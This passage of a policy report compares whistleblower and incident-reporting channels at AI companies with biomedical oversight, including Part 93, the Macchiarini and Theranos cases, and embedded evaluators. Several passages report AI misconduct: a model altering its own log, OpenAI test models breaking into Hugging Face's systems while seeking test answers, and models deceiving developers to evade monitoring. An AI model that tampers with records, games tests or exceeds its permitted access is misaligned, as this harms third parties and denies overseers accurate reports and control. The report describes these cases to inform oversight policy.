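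Statistics also support caution about internal channels, though less strongly than it first appears. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. This does not mean that 95% of internal reporters suffer retaliation. A high figure is unsurprising because most whistleblowers start internally, and an employer can hardly punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if it never hears about the report.

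Internal reporting can benefit companies too. A George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies found that firms with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines. The reports may not be the cause, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. But the finding gives managers a reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news.

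### The procedure for research misconduct

The coordinator's hospital has much less freedom than an AI company. NIH funds her trial, so Part 93, the federal rule on research misconduct, applies. If she alleges that someone falsified the record by omitting the liver failure, the hospital has to go through these stages:

1. **Allegation.** The coordinator can make it in any form, including in conversation. It normally goes to the research integrity officer, who runs the hospital's misconduct procedure.
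2. **Assessment.** The officer promptly decides whether the alleged conduct would be research misconduct, whether Part 93 covers the research, and whether the allegation is credible and specific enough to lead to evidence. The rule sets no number of days for this.
3. **Inquiry.** The hospital secures the research records, notifies the accused doctor and takes a first look at the evidence. It has 90 days to decide whether the case needs a full investigation, and must document its reasons if it takes longer.
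4. **Investigation.** This must start within 30 days of that decision, and the hospital must inform the federal Office of Research Integrity. Investigators examine the records and interview witnesses, and the doctor can comment on a draft of their report. The hospital has 180 days for the whole stage, including the decision that follows, unless the federal office grants an extension.
5. **Institutional decision.** A senior official decides whether the doctor committed misconduct. This cannot be the research integrity officer, so the person who ran the process doesn't also give the verdict.
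6. **Federal oversight.** The hospital sends its record of the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which can ask for more work or make its own finding. The government can then require supervision of the doctor's research or bar him from federal funding for some years. He can contest the finding before an administrative judge.

A case that uses all the time allowed takes about ten months after the assessment, and many take longer. In its 2024 revision, the government lengthened both main time limits, which had been 60 days for an inquiry and 120 days for an investigation.

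The hospital must secure the records before or when it tells the doctor about the allegation, which leaves him little chance to change them. OpenAI's description of its process includes gathering documents but doesn't commit the company to securing them before the accused person hears of the report.

Part 93 also has a confidentiality rule, which SB 53 lacks. Until the hospital makes its final decision, it may reveal the identities of the coordinator, the doctor and the witnesses only to people who need to know. The rule does not guarantee anonymity, and if a trial has only one coordinator, the doctor will probably guess who reported him. SB 53 keeps the reporter better informed. It requires the AI company to update her every month, while Part 93 does not even require the hospital to tell the coordinator whether her allegation led to an investigation.

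Very few allegations end in a federal finding. The Office of Research Integrity received more than 400 allegations in 2012, a record at the time, and made findings in 14 cases. In recent years it has usually announced about a dozen findings a year at most. Many allegations concern research outside the office's remit or are too vague to pursue, and others involve honest errors, so the low number doesn't mean that most accusers were wrong.

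Institutions may also drop some well-founded allegations early. The office normally hears of a case only when an institution decides to investigate, so it may not learn that a hospital wrongly dropped a complaint at the assessment or inquiry stage. The hospital must keep its records for seven years in case the office requests them, but the office may have no reason to do so if it never heard of the complaint.

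### Paolo Macchiarini at the Karolinska Institute

The procedure depends on an institution being willing to judge its own researchers, who may bring it money and fame. Paolo Macchiarini brought great fame to the Karolinska Institute, Sweden's leading medical university. In 2011 and 2012, at the neighbouring university hospital, he gave three patients plastic windpipes coated with their own stem cells. His papers described the results as promising. All three patients died, the last in 2017.

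Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Oscar Simonson, doctors who had cared for the patients or worked with Macchiarini, compared his papers with the medical records. In 2014 they reported to the institute's leadership that the papers made the patients' condition look far better than it was, and that he had operated without the necessary ethical approval.

The institute asked an outsider to examine the evidence, which many organisations would not have done. Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery from Uppsala University, concluded in May 2015 that Macchiarini had committed misconduct in seven papers. But Gerdin could only advise the vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, who made the decision. After considering Macchiarini's rebuttal, Hamsten cleared him of misconduct that August, accepting only that some of the work had fallen short of the institute's standards.

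The leadership had an interest in this result, because a finding against Macchiarini would have raised the question of why the institute had hired him. An external inquiry later found that the institute had ignored negative references. Such a conflict of interest can affect a decision even if nobody acts dishonestly.

The case reopened because of journalists. In January 2016 Vanity Fair reported that Macchiarini had exaggerated his qualifications, and a Swedish television documentary showed what had happened to his patients. Hamsten resigned the following month, admitting that he had misjudged Macchiarini, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March. In 2018 it found him and several co-authors guilty of misconduct. In 2023 a Swedish appeal court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for gross assault on the three patients.

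The four doctors were largely right, but they said that hospital managers had threatened them with dismissal. They also faced a police complaint for looking at the patients' records, though it led to no charges. In 2018 the institute held Grinnemo responsible for misconduct as a co-author of one of the early papers, and it criticised others in the group. It argued that reporting a problem later doesn't cancel an author's responsibility for a paper. That is defensible as a general rule, but it gives co-authors, who often know most about a false paper, a strong reason to keep quiet.

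A tester at an AI company who signs a safety assessment and then learns that a colleague removed an alarming result may also fear sharing the blame if she reports it. The company could promise to take a prompt report into account when deciding on discipline, without promising immunity.

Sweden responded by taking these decisions away from universities. Since January 2020, universities have had to refer suspected research misconduct to a national board, whose chair must have experience as a judge. American institutions still make the first decision, but after an investigation like the one into Macchiarini, federal officials would receive the file and could reach their own finding. No Swedish body routinely did this in 2015.

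### Freedom to Speak Up guardians

Most concerns at work are less dramatic than Macchiarini's operations, and many employees want advice before they accuse anyone. Since 2016, the National Health Service in England has had Freedom to Speak Up guardians for this purpose, and every hospital trust must have one. The lawyer Robert Francis recommended the role in a 2015 review, after an inquiry he led into appalling care at Stafford Hospital found that staff had been afraid to speak up or had been ignored by managers.

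A guardian listens to an employee, helps her decide what to do and passes the concern to someone who can deal with it. The guardian does not normally investigate, but should check that the employee gets an answer and is not punished. Guardians work for the trusts whose managers they may have to challenge, so they need direct access to the chief executive and the board.

Guardians recorded about 7,000 cases in 2017–18, just over 32,000 in 2023–24 and about 38,000 the year after. In 2023–24, roughly one case in five concerned patient safety or the quality of care, and nearly two in five concerned inappropriate behaviour by colleagues. Only about a tenth of the reports were anonymous, which suggests that many employees will give their name to someone they trust. In about 4% of cases, the employee said they had suffered for speaking up.

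More cases could mean staff trust the guardians more, or that they have more to complain about. The health service's annual staff survey suggests that trust has not grown much. The share of staff who feel safe raising any concern has stayed at around 62% since 2021, while the number of cases has risen sharply. Only about half are confident that their employer would deal with the problem. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for an AI company if 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The English health service would probably miss that standard after a decade of effort.

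In July 2025, a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended closing the National Guardian's Office, which trains guardians and publishes their figures, and passing its functions to other bodies. The government accepted this but kept the guardians in hospitals. If nobody outside the trusts collects comparable figures, hospitals where staff have stopped reporting will be harder to notice.

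### Safeguards an AI company could adopt

A company with a few thousand employees could appoint someone like a guardian within weeks. This person should answer to a board committee and have no part in decisions about releasing models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Meta's chief AI officer do not fit that description. The tester could ask the guardian whether an altered log is worth reporting, and let the guardian pass the concern on without naming her. A guardian with no technical background would need help from engineers, who would have to keep the matter confidential. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and Google full marks for the independence and resources of their investigators, and OpenAI and Meta half marks.

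Fixed stages would suit some AI reports better than others. The misconduct procedure handles questions of fact reasonably well, such as whether a manager removed a result from a safety report or a company ignored its own framework. It is poorly suited to judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, because that decision has to be made under uncertainty, usually within days, and a ten-month investigation would finish long after the launch.

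An AI company could therefore commit to deciding within, say, three days of a serious report whether to delay a release or restrict a model, and then investigate at a normal pace. Part 93 similarly requires an institution to notify the Office of Research Integrity immediately, at any stage of a case, if it believes public health or safety is at risk. The company should copy the relevant records before either step, especially in the tester's case, because the model has already altered one log and might alter others.

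Outside review is the hardest safeguard to adopt, and hiring a reviewer is not enough. In the Karolinska case, Gerdin was independent and competent, but the vice-chancellor could overrule him. AI companies have the same problem with internal review. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safety decisions. Executives are unlikely to give an outsider a veto over a product worth billions of dollars, and they could reasonably object that a reviewer who loses nothing from a delay may be too cautious.

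AI companies would find it easier to let an outsider read the files of closed cases. Once a year, a reviewer bound by confidentiality could examine every report the company had dismissed, including those that never reached a formal investigation, and give the findings directly to the board. This would catch some of the early dismissals that American research oversight misses, and it would not delay a launch. The reviewer could not undo a bad release, but managers might be slower to dismiss a report if they knew an outsider would read the file.

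The company could also publish how many reports it received and what it did about them. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published such statistics. An AI company that received only two or three reports in a year could publish a range to avoid helping anyone guess who made them.

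## Reporting to regulators, outside evaluators and the public

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cite The New York Times.

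An employee who gets such an answer may decide to report outside the company. The report's effect depends on whether the recipient can keep her name secret, judge her claim and act on it. The table compares the outside recipients available to AI employees with two that biomedical staff can use.

| Recipient | Can it keep her name secret? | Can it judge the claim? | Can it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
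| California's attorney general | Mostly, though the office may pass reports to other officials | Little AI expertise so far | Yes, if the company broke a law; otherwise uncertain |
| EU AI Office | Yes, through an anonymous inbox | Yes, and it can demand access to the model | Yes, if the company breached the EU AI Act |
| Federal laboratory regulator | Usually | Yes, against detailed standards | Yes, up to closing a laboratory |
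| Hospital and laboratory accreditors | Usually | Yes | Yes, but they rarely withdraw accreditation |
| Evaluators working inside AI companies | No legal guarantee | Yes, often better than any official | Only by informing the company's board or the public |
| Journalists | Usually, though the company may guess | Only with expert help | Only by publishing |

### California's attorney general

The state attorney general is the main outside recipient under SB 53, because no federal agency has the specific task of reading such reports.

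The confidentiality rules are fairly good. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. It also requires the attorney general to publish a yearly summary of them from 2027, leaving out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. A separate section of the Labor Code requires the attorney general's office to run a hotline for reports of lawbreaking by any employer and to keep the caller's name confidential during the initial review.

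Under SB 53, the attorney general may pass a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the law does not require it to consider the risk to the employee. This is a weakness because a detailed technical report could identify its author even without her name on it.

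Judging whether the report is right may be harder than protecting it. Ganz and Koch wrote soon after SB 53 passed that California's government had barely any AI expertise, although the attorney general's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert. One expert would not be enough to check whether a model helps with biological weapons. The office would also need the model, a secure place to run it and a biologist who could assess the answers. It could hire consultants, but many of the best-qualified people work for the company or its competitors. The suit against OpenAI suggests that the office can build a technical case quickly once an attack has left evidence on someone else's servers, but a tester's prediction comes with much less evidence.

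If the company has broken SB 53, the attorney general can sue for civil penalties. SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk when the company has broken no law, but it gives the attorney general no express power to stop the model that poses the risk. The attorney general could argue that releasing a dangerous model is unfair under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair as well as unlawful business practices and which the state relies on in its suit against OpenAI. The office could also ask a court to prevent a public nuisance before anyone is hurt. Both arguments are untested for a danger of this kind, and a judge would want strong evidence before blocking a product based on a forecast. If no law has been broken, the attorney general may therefore be able to do little with the employee's warning except ask questions and forward it.

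### The EU AI Office

The AI Office opened its AI Act Whistleblower Tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use it to report in any EU language. It also takes reports about providers of AI systems that fall within the office's enforcement powers.

The whistleblower uploads her documents to a secure inbox, where she can check on progress and answer questions without giving her name. This is much better than an anonymous letter, because a claim about a model nearly always needs follow-up. Officials will want to know which version she tested, what prompts she used, and whether the result appeared more than once.

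The EU Whistleblower Directive gives national authorities seven days to acknowledge a report. They then have three months, or six in justified cases, to tell the reporter what they have done or plan to do. Those deadlines apply to member states' authorities. In its description of the tool, the Commission promises updates but does not say when. It also gives no figures on use, so employees deciding whether to trust the tool cannot find out how many people have tried it or what came of their reports. The office could publish yearly totals, as California's attorney general must, without endangering anyone.

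During the tool's first eight months, the office could receive reports about general-purpose models, but it could not enforce the rules on them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office's new powers allow it to demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Access to the model matters most for a whistleblower because it lets officials check her claim themselves.

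The office prefers to discuss problems with the company first, in "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers only if those fail. Dialogue is quicker than litigation and may fix the problem. But if officials suddenly ask about one obscure weakness, the company may conclude that someone tipped them off. The office could hide the source by including the question among many others.

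Companies that put a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 also generally have until August 2027 to comply, so a danger in such a model may not yet be a breach.

### What Theranos employees reported, and to whom

Biomedical regulators have had longer to learn how to use whistleblowers' reports, but even they can miss one. Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed that its Edison device could run many medical tests on a few drops of finger-prick blood. Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw that its results were often unreliable, and both left in the spring of 2014.

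Shortly before he left, Shultz wrote under a false name to New York State's laboratory regulator about proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends a laboratory samples whose contents it already knows and checks the laboratory's results. Federal rules require the laboratory to treat these samples exactly like patients' samples. Theranos ran some patients' tests on the Edison but reported proficiency results from ordinary commercial machines. A New York official replied that this sounded like a form of cheating and would violate state and federal requirements. Shultz then filed an anonymous complaint with the state's investigators.

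No known inspection followed the anonymous complaint to New York regulators about Theranos. The company did its testing in California and Arizona, where New York had little authority, and an anonymous complaint may have seemed less urgent than it was.

Cheung wrote in September 2015 to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that certifies clinical laboratories. Theranos's lawyers had already threatened to sue her because they suspected her of talking to a reporter. She gave her name anyway and described how staff discarded inconvenient measurements when the device failed its quality checks. Federal inspectors arrived within days.

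Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services found that Theranos's laboratory failed to meet several basic federal conditions. The failure in its blood-clotting tests put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the agency's most serious category. Doctors use those tests to set doses of blood thinners, and a wrong dose can cause a stroke or a fatal bleed. Theranos later voided two years of results from its Edison blood-testing machines. In July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, from owning or running a laboratory for two years. Theranos appealed. In a settlement the next year, the agency withdrew the revocation, and the company paid $30,000 and agreed to stay out of laboratory testing for two years.

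Cheung's letter achieved more than routine oversight had. A state inspector had visited the laboratory in December 2013 without seeing the room where the Edison devices stood. The inspectors who read her letter knew what to ask for. They were also lucky that The Wall Street Journal began publishing its investigation of Theranos a few weeks later, which made it harder for the company to dismiss criticism.

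The New York official recognised a violation from a short email alone because a rule already said how laboratories must handle proficiency samples. SB 53 has no comparably simple rule. If an AI company ran its safety tests on a more cautious version of a model than the one it released, an employee could report that the company's published account was materially misleading, but a carefully worded account might not qualify as misleading. Legislators could borrow the laboratory rule almost unchanged and require companies to run safety tests on the model they release, so that an official with no AI training could understand the report.

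### Accreditors that hear from staff directly

Private organisations also accredit American hospitals and laboratories. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, generally accepts a hospital accredited by the Joint Commission without inspecting it separately. The College of American Pathologists accredits laboratories in a similar way. Few hospitals could afford to lose their accreditation, so accreditors can attach conditions to it.

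The Joint Commission requires hospitals to let anyone who provides care report a concern about safety or quality directly to the commission, without asking a manager first. Hospitals must tell staff about this right and may not discipline them for using it. The College of American Pathologists requires laboratories to have a policy against punishing employees who complain to the college or to a regulator. Laboratories must also display a notice explaining how to contact the college, which promises to keep complaints confidential.

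The notice dates from a scandal in Baltimore. For over a year, until August 2003, the laboratory at Maryland General Hospital gave more than 450 patients HIV and hepatitis results that might have been wrong, because staff had overridden a faulty machine's warnings. The college inspected the laboratory during that time and accredited it. The state discovered the problem only after a former technician, Kristin Turner, complained. She said the machine had infected her with HIV and hepatitis C. The college began requiring the notice in 2004, and the Government Accountability Office later found that complaints had risen considerably. Publicity may explain some of the increase, but it seems likely that many laboratory workers had not known whom to call.

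Accreditors are weaker at enforcement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that about 350 hospitals kept their Joint Commission accreditation in 2014 while violating Medicare's requirements. Withdrawing accreditation can close a hospital that a town needs, and accreditors depend on fees from the organisations they inspect. If a nurse calls the commission, someone competent will probably read her report, but a severe sanction is unlikely.

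### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

No AI company needs accreditation, but several invite independent groups to examine their models. In early October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how much employees may tell these groups.

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

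OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

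The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Each of them described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI cited his communication with METR, but only orally.
- Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, as Koch recounts.
- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. She said she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes.

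On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny leaking to the press concerns about the company's ability to monitor its Astra model, and say they followed the working norms of the time. They argue that if normal conduct can become a reason for dismissal within a month, their former colleagues have to guess what is still allowed.

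Both sides could be partly right. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it more than OpenAI wanted. OpenAI has published no evidence, though it may have legal reasons for not discussing former staff in detail. The use of disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak, because people also use them for ordinary privacy, and the deleted messages can't be used to clear anyone. It would help to know whether, before the dismissals, OpenAI had a written rule on what employees could tell evaluators.

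A hospital that dismissed a nurse for calling the Joint Commission would violate a condition of its accreditation, but OpenAI is not subject to a similar condition. California's whistleblower laws might not protect an employee who told an outside evaluator such as METR about a real and serious danger, because SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports.

Constantin reports that on 29 October Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked Sam Altman, the chief executive, to promise not to fire people who share safety information. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR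 was among the evaluators the company announced in November.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months but belongs to another organisation. The evaluator could be a very good person for employees to take concerns to, because she understands the technology and is in the same building.

Anthropic was the first AI lab to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had this access and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

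Altman had called employee-like access "a great idea" in September. OpenAI's programme, which it announced on 16 November, is more limited. It began with pilots by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its main terms are these:

- Its staff have six weeks, from early December, to study a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI must approve each of them.
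- They may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, receives the full report. Transluce can also take disputes to it directly.

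Apollo Research has more time and a wider subject. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their own training or the company's controls. The team's access is also limited, but it may explain the limits publicly.

Many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes them because nobody forced OpenAI to invite credible outsiders. That seems fair, but the ban on publishing about internal models is a serious limit for a whistleblower. The model that altered its own log was doing routine internal work. If OpenAI used such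 a model only internally, Transluce could tell the committee about it but not the public.

It is less clear whether employees may speak freely to these evaluators than what the evaluators may see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on discussions with employees. Transluce's summary of its terms covers access, payment, staffing, disputes and publication, but includes no promise that OpenAI won't retaliate against an employee over a conversation it dislikes. Even a protocol with strong protections for employees would be a company policy that OpenAI could change.

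Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners highlights a protection that AI employees lack. Federal law prohibits insured banks from firing an employee for giving a federal banking regulator information about a possible violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Anthropic's staff have no equivalent protection when they talk to METR. Congress could provide it by adding independent evaluators to the recipients of protected disclosures in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

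The evaluators need protection too. Ganz and Koch point out that a company can use a nondisclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from reporting a catastrophic risk to a regulator, or even to the company's own board. Transluce has negotiated a route to the board committee, but a less well-known organisation might not be able to. An employee who confides in an evaluator should therefore ask what the evaluator is allowed to do with the information. She should also avoid writing to the evaluator on a computer her employer supplied, since Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices and infrastructure.

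### Telling the press or the public

Public disclosure is the only route that does not depend on an official or a board choosing to act. It is also the hardest to reverse, because a newspaper that publishes a trade secret or instructions for misusing a model cannot take them back. Laws that protect public disclosure therefore usually set conditions on it.

Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive protects a person who goes public with a breach of EU law in two situations. In the first, she has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally beforehand, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

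In the second, she may go public at once, but needs reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- The breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because it could cause irreversible damage.
- If she reported to the authority, she would risk retaliation.
- The authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is itself involved.

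National laws that protect journalists' sources may help her even if she meets none of these conditions.

A company can train, test and release an AI model within three months, so the exception for irreversible damage could matter more. Suppose a European company plans to publish a model's weights tomorrow, although its own tests found that the model helps with biological weapons. Nobody can recall the weights once strangers have copied them. An employee who told a newspaper tonight would have a good argument under Article 15 if the release would breach the AI Act. If she also published the test questions and answers, she would find it harder to show that she needed to disclose so much.

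Neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower statute expressly protects an employee who speaks to the press, even if the danger is urgent and the attorney general has repeatedly ignored her reports. If she were fired over an interview, she could argue in court that the dismissal violated public policy, but she couldn't know in advance whether a judge would agree.

There are good reasons to make an employee try an official first. She may be wrong, and the attorney general can check her claim quietly, while a newspaper's readers cannot. If the law protected every public statement, companies might also show sensitive test results to fewer staff, leaving fewer people able to notice a danger. But these reasons don't justify leaving her unprotected after the official has done nothing. California could adopt Article 15's first condition without encouraging anyone to start with the press.

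A journalist's promise of confidentiality only partly protects a source. California's constitution shields reporters from contempt if they refuse to name a source, but a company can still work out who the source was. Tyler Shultz spoke in confidence to John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who investigated Theranos. Theranos identified him, and its lawyers confronted him at the home of his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, who sat on the company's board. His parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees.

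Jacob Coxon had already resigned from Anthropic when he issued his public warning, so he had no job there to lose. Within days, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that a House Democrat wanted Congress to act "with urgency". Coxon's concern was about the whole industry and did not depend on a secret document, so a private report to a regulator would have suited it badly. An employee who knows about a hidden flaw in one model, by contrast, needs someone to examine the evidence, which most readers of a public warning could not do.

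A public hearing can combine some of the advantages of reporting to government and going public. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, urged AI whistleblowers to testify while the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), and Coxon testified at Menin's request. New York's section 740 counts an elected local council as a public body, so an AI employee covered by that law should be protected if she testifies at a hearing into her employer's dangerous practices, even if reporters are present. Section 740 would not expressly protect her for giving reporters the same information outside the hearing.

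## The organisation's own duty to report incidents

A whistleblower has an easier case if the law already required her organisation to report the event. Failing to report it is then a breach of the law, and an employee who tells the authorities about that failure is reporting an ordinary violation. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that a reportable event happened and that the organisation did not report it, but she doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger.

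An AI employee may find the second point hard to establish. Under SB 53, companies send incident reports to a state office, and the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from California's public records law. LawAI says companies have an incentive to tell staff about their reports, because this would prevent needless letters to the attorney general, but nothing requires them to.

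This is less of a problem in drug trials. A company that reports an unexpected reaction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must also notify every doctor who is testing the drug. If the coordinator's patient has liver failure and the hospital receives no notice, the coordinator knows that the company either sent no report or decided that the drug did not cause it. AI laws could similarly require a developer to send each incident report to its safety staff.

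### Four biomedical duties

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials (21 CFR 312.32) | A serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused | The FDA and the doctors testing the drug | 15 days; the FDA must hear of deaths and life-threatening reactions within 7 |
| Federally supported research on people (45 CFR 46.108) | An unanticipated problem involving risk to participants or others, or serious or continuing noncompliance | The ethics review board, the institution's officials, the funding agency and the Office for Human Research Protections | "Prompt", with no number of days |
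| NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA | A significant accident, illness or violation in work with engineered genetic material | NIH | 30 days, but immediately for some exposures |
| Select Agent rules, on listed dangerous pathogens and toxins | Theft, loss or release | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture | Immediately, with a written report within 7 days |

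Under the drug rule, the doctor in the coordinator's trial reports the liver failure to the company sponsoring the trial. The company decides whether the reaction was serious and unexpected and whether there is evidence that the drug caused it. A single case can be enough evidence, because the regulation names liver injury as an uncommon event that is strongly associated with drugs. For most reactions, the 15 days to report start only once the company decides that the event qualifies, so it can gain time by deciding slowly. But liver failure is life-threatening, so the company has seven days from when it first receives the information.

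The other duties can apply even if nobody is harmed. Guidance from the Office for Human Research Protections describes a participant who receives ten times the planned dose because of a pharmacy error and feels no ill effects. The institution must report the error because it put the participant at greater risk. An institution must also report the theft of a researcher's unencrypted laptop that holds participants' answers about illegal drug use. Under the Select Agent rules, a laboratory must report a missing vial even if someone finds it the next day.

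### Reports that never arrived

For most of the past decade, American laboratories have reported about 130 to 250 releases of select agents a year, and roughly ten losses. Most releases were small accidents, such as a needle prick or a leak in protective equipment, and hardly any made anyone ill. These figures cover only what laboratories chose to report, and several cases suggest the true numbers are higher.

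In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, after cleaning a chamber in which researchers exposed animals to the bacteria. The university did not report the infection, and the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, discovered it a year later by requesting the university's records under Texas law. Federal officials then suspended the university's select agent research, and the university paid a $1 million fine. Public records requests would rarely expose an unreported incident at an AI lab, because private companies do not have to answer them.

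A laboratory may also persuade itself that it need not report an incident. In December 2019, an air hose came off a trainee's protective hood at the University of Wisconsin–Madison during work with a modified bird flu virus. The journalist Alison Young reports in *Pandora's Gamble* (2023) that the university decided the trainee had not been at risk and told NIH only two months later. NIH replied that the university should have reported the incident immediately, because the agency's guidelines cover potential as well as actual exposures in such laboratories.

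After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, NIH reminded researchers running similar trials that they had to report serious adverse events to it immediately. They sent in 691 reports, but had reported only 39 of those events on time. Some of the others may have reached the FDA under its separate rule, but NIH had been overseeing the field without most of this information.

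### What AI developers must report

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A critical safety incident | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same | The Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | The same | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
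| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident | The AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The deadlines come from a summary by METR. All three states shorten theirs to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The states also use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

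- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

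A company therefore has no duty under this definition to report the theft of its most powerful model if nobody is hurt, whereas a laboratory that lost a vial of anthrax would have to telephone the government immediately.

The EU's triggers for reporting are broader. The code counts the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, and serious harm can include damage to property, the environment or fundamental rights. The code also requires much more information. A company must explain the root cause and its response, send an update at least every four weeks, and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that the American state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

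California also requires reports that do not depend on an incident. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena warn that, in general, requiring a company to report its assessments without setting a minimum standard for them gives it a reason to make fewer or shallower ones. If a company stopped making assessments, an employee who found out might not be able to show that it had failed to file a required report.

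### The Hugging Face attack

The first large test of these rules came in July 2026, after AI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. The company had already informed law enforcement but did not know whose models were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, and they had broken in while looking for the answers to the test.

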